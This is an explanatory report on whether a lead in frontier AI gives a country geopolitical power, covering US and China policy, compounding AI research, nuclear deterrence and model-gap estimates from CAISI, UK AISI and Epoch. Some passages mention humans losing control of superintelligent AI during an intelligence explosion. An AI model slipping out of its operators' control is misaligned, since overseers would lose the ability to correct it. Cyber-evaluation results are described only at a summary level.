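# Geopolitical advantage from the most capable AI models, and government demand for oversight

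## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the main fields of rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China. Many officials, company leaders and scholars believe that the country whose developers build the most capable AI models will gain outsized power over others through its armed forces, intelligence services and economy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the strongest form of this belief, though they argue against racing on that basis. On this view, the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people, could go on to dominate the world. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for one actor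 to impose its will on all the others. Most versions of the belief involve a much smaller advantage, and many don't specify what the leading country would lead in.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 is unremarkable by the end of 2026. Governments are interested in these models because they are general-purpose. Older military AI systems each did one job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, while a single frontier model can write software, summarise intercepted messages and look for weaknesses in a bank's security.

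Developers need chips, data, algorithms and researchers to make the most capable AI models. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. The data is text, computer code, images and, increasingly, material that other AI systems have generated. Algorithms are the methods for using chips and data to produce a capable model, and few researchers can improve them.

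Training starts with a neural network full of more or less random numbers. The developer's software feeds the network a passage of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next guess better. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem. More computing power and data have so far improved performance at a fairly predictable rate, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the big laboratories expect this pattern to hold, though other researchers doubt it. AI coding agents also now do a crucial part of the engineering, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so a good model helps developers build the next one.

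Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which contain everything the model learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the researchers, data or expense that went into making it. Stolen weights are a finished product that can be copied for almost nothing, unlike stolen drawings of a fighter aircraft, which still require a factory.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for abuse, turn a customer away or switch the whole service off. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using the newest models of the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, as the conservative news site RedState reported in *Trump* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall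 the model afterwards, and no government can decide who uses it. Rivals can also copy a closed model's abilities, though more slowly, by buying access, collecting the answers and training their own model on them. This is called distillation, and it can pass on much of a model's ability cheaply.

### Four things that "leading" can mean

Leading in AI usually means having the best model. The lead is measured in months, as the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. In late 2026 the strongest models on general sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the best open-weight models. When Trump said in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot", the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the statement half true. In its article *Trump says the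 U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, Tuquero (2026) reported that experts put the gap between the two countries' models at a few months. It is harder to establish how such a gap is estimated and how long it lasts. The number of models a country produces is a poor substitute for this measure. Segal gives forty notable models for the United States in 2024, fifteen for China and three for Europe, but a country with three models could in principle have the best one.

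Leading can also mean having the most computing power, and by that measure the American lead is much larger. As of May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do together, and China had 15 percent. Those figures are a year and a half old, and companies have built a great deal since. Still, in January 2026 Tuquero found a "commanding" American lead in the quality and quantity of chips, alongside the slim lead in models. Computing power also matters after training because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once, so two countries with equally good models could get very unequal amounts of work out of them.

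A country might instead lead by using AI the most. Economists call the spread of a technology into everyday use diffusion. The *Opinion of the State Council* on China's "AI Plus" programme calls for integrating AI widely and deeply into every sector of the economy and society. The United States also wants other countries to use its AI. In an executive order of July 23, 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, President Trump declared that the United States must lead in frontier AI and must also see its technology and standards "adopted worldwide". Countries without a leading model have the most reason to hope that use matters most. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among those betting that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, though whether they are right is disputed.

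A country can also lead by controlling part of the AI supply chain, though no country controls all of it. An American company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The Netherlands has no notable frontier model, yet it could do more to hold back a rival's chip industry than most countries that do have good models. American restrictions on China rely on Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agreeing to hurt their own companies' business there, and by June 2025 Trump had given those four reason to reconsider, as Axios observed in *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Control over part of the supply chain mostly lets a country deny things to others, and does not by itself give that country a better model.

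A country can lead in AI models, computing power or control of the supply chain without leading in all three, so a claim that it leads in AI may be true in one sense and false in another. Politicians seldom say which sense they mean. The United States is slightly ahead in models and far ahead in computing power, but its control of the supply chain depends on cooperation from others.

### How the claim entered state policy

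On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips. The same plan also called for China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025.

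Six weeks later, on September 1, Vladimir Putin gave the claim its best-known wording when he told students, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credits the remark with moving AI from the laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon" to the forefront of international politics. People who quote it tend to leave out that Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised to share Russian know-how, according to AP's *Putin* (2017). He was speaking at a school event, and Russia has since built none of the leading models, so the remark is probably better evidence of how the idea caught on than of whether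 it is correct.

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in American policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For foundational ones, such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Under the old policy, China could keep improving as long as the United States stayed comfortably ahead, but under the new one any Chinese progress in those chips counts as a loss.

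Three weeks after the speech, on October 7, the Commerce Department introduced its chip controls. An export control forbids giving listed goods, software or technology to foreigners without a licence. These controls covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced semiconductors, and they barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip plants without a licence. If a Chinese-owned plant made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a rough measure of how fine the circuitry is), officials would presume that a licence should be refused. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) recorded that Commerce officials tied the rules to Sullivan's phrase at a briefing the following week. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a senior official also justified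 the controls partly by China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

In 2017, China justified its AI strategy partly on the grounds that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a national strategy. Five years later, American officials cited the Chinese strategy. Each government could use the other's belief in AI's strategic importance to support its own, even if that belief were false.

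By 2024 the language was bolder. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, as Rendall and colleagues recount. On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also directed officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's 2023 AI safety order that conflicted with this policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, compares the AI race to the space race in its first paragraph. It says the winner will be whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem", which is not quite the same as having the best model.

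On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a social media post that RedState reproduced. Taken literally, this is close to a tautology. It came amid a string of posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That same month, his administration made "super intelligence", or SI, the official federal name for AI. The White House defended the name as reflecting "the full promise" of the technology, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). In American government papers from then on, the term does not imply abilities beyond those of humans, as it normally does when researchers use it.

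### An asset that governments do not own

The comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the space race are imperfect because the government paid for that work and owned the results, whereas private companies build frontier models, largely with private money. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. These figures leave out the Pentagon's spending and cover different years, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

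A government that believes AI decides world power therefore depends on firms that can refuse its requests. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while, as Segal notes, Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. China has less of this problem. Its developers are also companies, and their interests do not always match the state's, but Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

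The companies that own the models also know more about them than governments do. They see a model's abilities months before anyone outside does, and they keep some models for internal use. Segal warns that sudden jumps in ability may catch governments unprepared, or that governments may not know about weaknesses shared by many systems. Even the developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, a reading of the 2025 plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats this as a national security risk in its own right. Trump insisted in September 2026 that Washington already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies, but officials may have the power to punish a company and still not know what its next model will be able to do.

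Two government bodies exist largely to narrow this gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. It works with AI companies to test their frontier models for national security risks, and the 2025 plan also assigned it to evaluate Chinese models. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, also as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models from abroad and does its own research.

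Such testing is one form of oversight, which here means the ways a government learns what a model can do and influences its development, release or use. A government trying to lead in AI may still want oversight, even though tests take time. By June 2026 Trump had signed an order asking companies to share advanced models before release, less than two weeks after he postponed a similar one for fear of losing ground to China, according to a news report circulated by Senator Banks's office (2026). This raises two questions. Does a lead in AI models give a country power over others? And how does believing that it does affect the way governments treat their rivals and the domestic companies they now depend on?

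## How could a lead in AI become power over other countries?

A better AI model does not by itself make another country do anything. People who expect a lead in AI to bring power over others are relying on an argument with several steps, though they rarely set them all out. It has four premises:

1. One country's developers get ahead of everyone else's.
2. The lead lasts, or grows.
3. The leading country turns its lead into military, economic or intelligence power.
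4. Rivals cannot offset that power in time, whether by catching up or by other means.

If all four hold, the leading country can get others to do things they would otherwise refuse to do. Hardly anyone disputes that some country will be ahead, but people disagree about what happens next. Turning a lead into power also requires the leading country to stay in control of its AI, which people tend to leave unsaid. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the point on which believers in dominance disagree with those who expect human extinction. Both groups expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, but only the believers in dominance expect its operators to keep control of it.

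### Three versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), he defined it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The definition doesn't specify how long a lead must be, so a few weeks could be enough if they covered enough progress, while several years might not be.

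In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31 in a 100-hour ground war. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

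Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. AI might then go from about human level to well beyond it in a few months. The Gulf War is an awkward comparison for this claim, because the coalition already had its tanks, aircraft and trained crews when the fighting started. A country a few months ahead in AI would still have to build the equipment and train the crews.

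In its essay *2028* (May 14, 2026), Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but would have to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese developers from distilling American models and speed up their own use of AI. In its favourable scenario, American models make a leap in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. This lead brings stronger cyber defences, deterrence and more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI rules. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by spreading them faster through its economy and security services. Most of the measures it proposes would hold back its own competitors, so its reasons for them should count for more than the fact that it supports them.

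Because of these differences, proof that no country could dominate all the others would refute Aschenbrenner's argument but not most of Anthropic's.

### How a country would use its lead

People who believe a lead in AI could bring dominance expect the leader to use its AI first for AI research, which would preserve the lead long enough to matter. A developer with the best model can use many copies of it to write training code, run experiments and look for more efficient algorithms. This work produces the next model sooner, and that model is better at the same work. Because the work requires computing power, Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Amadori and colleagues describe the strongest form of this belief, which is that once AI does most or all of the research, any gap between the leader and the rest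 can only grow.

Military gains from AI would come fastest in software. Anthropic expects that a government with a new model that is better at autonomous targeting or coordinating drones would field it within weeks. New weapons take longer, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). However good an AI system's design for a drone swarm, people still have to set up factories and production lines and make "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and then an army has to learn to use the result. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which probably depends more on its government and society than on its models. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove the production bottleneck,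 with automated factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, though the robots would have to be built first.

Intelligence work needs much less construction, so a lead of a few months could bring an advantage soonest there. In a February 2026 paper on AI and international security, OpenAI lists three abilities among the most important for states: faster scientific discovery, better planning in complex strategic competition, and sharper awareness of events. A spy agency with a good model and plenty of chips could read far more intercepted material than its analysts could, and the same model might help it break into the networks the material comes from. The agency still could not learn everything. Fearon gives the example of a general who privately tosses a coin to choose between several lines of attack. No AI could determine which one the general will use, at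 least until the order goes out.

A lead could bring economic power through growth. Aschenbrenner thinks that growth rates in the tens of percent a year are plausible, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would be far larger than the rest. A bigger economy can pay for bigger armed forces, though building them takes years. A lead could bring power faster if other countries came to depend on the leader's models. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries run on foreign models, the supplier's government can threaten to cut them off, and the American restrictions of June 2026 showed how suddenly that can happen. Anthropic worries that Huawei and Alibaba data centres across poorer countries could run cheap Chinese models and give Beijing influence over those markets. A supplier can have this kind of power without the best model in the world, as long as customers would struggle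 to replace the one they use.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the AI in two countries doubles in capability every D months, and one country follows the same path as the other but L months behind. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's. With a six-month lag, that is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every 12 months, and 4 times as capable if it doubles every 3 months.

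| Lag | Ability doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do, however fast both countries improve. It grows when progress speeds up, or when the follower improves more slowly than the leader. Believers in dominance have in mind a lead that compounds because the leader's better AI does better research. For example, if the leader starts out 1.5 times as capable and doubles its capability every 3 months, while the follower doubles every 6 months, then after a year the leader has improved sixteenfold and the follower fourfold, and the ratio has grown from 1.5 to 6.

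The units are illustrative, since there is no agreed unit of AI ability. The closest is from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that this task length doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, half the earlier estimate of seven months. A follower six months behind could do tasks a little over half as long as the leader's at the earlier rate, but less than a third as long at the newer one. The measure covers only coding, which developers put disproportionate effort into.

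Power also does not grow in proportion to ability, so an army whose models can handle tasks four times as long is not four times as strong. The extra ability may be worth very little if the rival's model is already good enough for the job, or a great deal if, for instance, it is just enough to get into a network that the rival's model cannot defend.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose internal data METR examined from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent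 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, mostly AI that assists human researchers, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

If ability had been doubling every 12 months, doubling that speed would raise the ratio of the leader's ability to that of a rival six months behind from 1.4 to 2, a real but modest change. METR thought it quite possible that the true speedup was 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress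 over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that disclosing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could copy its methods. That gives it a reason to keep them secret, but it also suggests that its advantage might not last if they became known.

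Some of the acceleration is also invisible to outsiders. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure by adding data from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had barely changed. A government that judges its rivals by the models on sale could likewise miss the acceleration.

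Anthropic's other figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

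Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in the weeks between, or he may have meant something looser than the October report, which was based on measurements.

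AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On three of its four measures, the best explanation was that these models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Once competitors copy a method like this, their progress speeds up too.

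A country widens its lead over a rival only if its progress speeds up by more than the rival's. None of these figures compares American developers with Chinese ones, who can also use AI in their research. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models for that purpose. So there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but much less that it is widening the gap between countries.

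### A rival that is only slightly behind

Even a country that kept its lead in AI might be unable to dominate a rival close behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI ability. Ability may build up gradually, with no single decisive step, so that a country would need to reach level 30 while its competitor was still at level 15 to dominate it. Believers in a race seem to imagine instead that there is some level N at which a country could dominate anyone at level N−1.

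The competitor would then only have to stay fairly close, and it plausibly could. Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, and the competitor can distil the leader's models or steal their weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a developer at the top level can keep out the best-resourced state hackers. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. A desperate competitor might also turn to sabotage.

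Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how much depends on whether a lead brings domination. Two countries each decide whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 points. In the first version, a country that races alone gets 4 points because it expects to dominate the other, which gets nothing. In the final version, domination is doubtful, so they cut the reward for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, with 1 point instead of 0, so the fear of being the only one not racing remains a reason to race. They respond that no rival is certain to race, and that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself.

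Believers in a decisive advantage reply that an intelligence explosion would take the leader through many levels before anyone could follow. There is some support for this, because if ability doubled every 3 months, a model stolen six months ago would have only a quarter of the ability of the leader's current one. The thief would have to keep stealing or improve the stolen model just as fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage. This gives the leader a good reason not to want an explosion, but it is less reassuring for the rival, because the leader could still dominate it if the leader kept control.

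The doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic is far from an explosion. Unless progress becomes much faster, a country with a lead of a few months can expect temporary, possibly valuable advantages over a close rival, but not domination.

### What nuclear weapons change

North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon uses this example to argue that even a huge technological lead does not let a country dominate a weaker one that can destroy some of its cities. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its weapons programme. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction.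 Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

To overcome an opponent's nuclear deterrent, a country would need AI that let it destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by providing sensors that find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

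Fearon doubts both possibilities. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the same time. Nobody can rehearse such a strike, so he doesn't see how even a very capable AI could estimate its odds of success. The defender can also add decoys, hide its launchers and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Russia is already working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

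Fearon has the stronger case for the foreseeable future because he mostly relies on measures states already know how to take, while Aschenbrenner relies on inventions that don't exist yet. Nobody can be so sure about AI far beyond human ability, and Rendall and colleagues compare speculating about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also warn that a country might be quick to use its weapons in a crisis because it feared a disarming strike, even if no rival could carry one out.

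Nuclear deterrence also has limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they can credibly threaten to use them only over vital interests. Fearon accepts that the first armies to make good use of advanced AI might seize marginal territory, much as an early start with drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because a foreign supplier has cut off its AI models or a foreign agency has intercepted its communications. A lead in AI could therefore give the United States or China some leverage over the other, but considerably more over countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor good models of their own.

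## How far ahead is the leader, and how long does a lead last?

A lead of a few months can bring some leverage over a close rival, so it matters whether the United States is two months ahead of China or nine. In 2026 people published estimates at both ends of that range, partly because they were measuring different things.

Most measurements start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can mark right or wrong. By these scores alone, the American lead can look small. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Six months later, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called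 it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower.

Nobody can tell from a percentage gap in test scores how long the follower needs to catch up, and the gap can vary widely with the choice of test. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a set of problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. It scored 96 percent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because the problems had become too easy to separate the two models. On a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

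### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

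Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to December 2025 found that every model at the top of this index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI instead compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries because the strongest open-weight models in that period were Chinese. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points on the index.

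At 14 points a year, though, 8 points should equal nearly seven months. The mismatch probably arises because companies release models every few months, so scores rise in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap despite these jumps. Matching the follower's model to the leader's next model above it makes the gap look short, and matching it to the next one below makes the gap look long. The blogger prefers the third method, which is to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those.

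The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and how far behind it appears depends on which American model it is compared with. Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher, came out five months before it. GPT-5, which scored slightly lower at 150, came out more than eight months before it. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equivalent to about nine months of progress, though some of that error probably affects every model alike and so doesn't change the comparison between them.

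A lead in points can also disappear much sooner than the conversion suggests. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A lead equivalent to four months of progress therefore lasted eight days at most, because OpenAI already had its next model well under way when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The same can be true of a foreign rival. Both of these companies are American, so the tie did not reduce the American lead over China.

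### What government testers found

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has published the most detailed evaluations of Chinese models. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models in place of students and benchmark tasks in place of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model completes the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which lets it compare models tested on partly different sets of tasks.

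On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own technical report implied a much smaller gap, with V4 roughly level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks, from five fields, before seeing any results, and included two whose questions had not leaked into training data. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. V4 did worst, relative to American models, on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. Developers can choose tests that flatter their models, so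 CAISI's eight-month estimate deserves more trust.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months. On cyber tasks (mostly hacking), it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of about four months. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 only on hacking and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

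The two institutes also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which drew attention when it was released on July 16. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The institutes did not estimate the gap in months and had only one benchmark for Kimi K3's overall cyber score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that across all abilities it was at least four months behind and probably six.

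Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap on Epoch's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

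| Tester | Model behind | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 4 |
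| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

CAISI is part of a government that wants to be seen as winning. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report was clear "that American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that its May 2026 chart showed a widening gap while an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant one. But CAISI's next estimates were more favourable to China than the one in May, which would be surprising if it were simply producing the results Lutnick wanted.

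Chinese models also win some comparisons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November 2026 the Israeli security firm A Security had models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws, more than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested, and cost a fraction as much. The firm tested no Anthropic model, and the best American model was from Google's cheaper Flash line. The result is therefore weak evidence about who leads at the frontier, but better evidence that the lead doesn't matter for some useful jobs.

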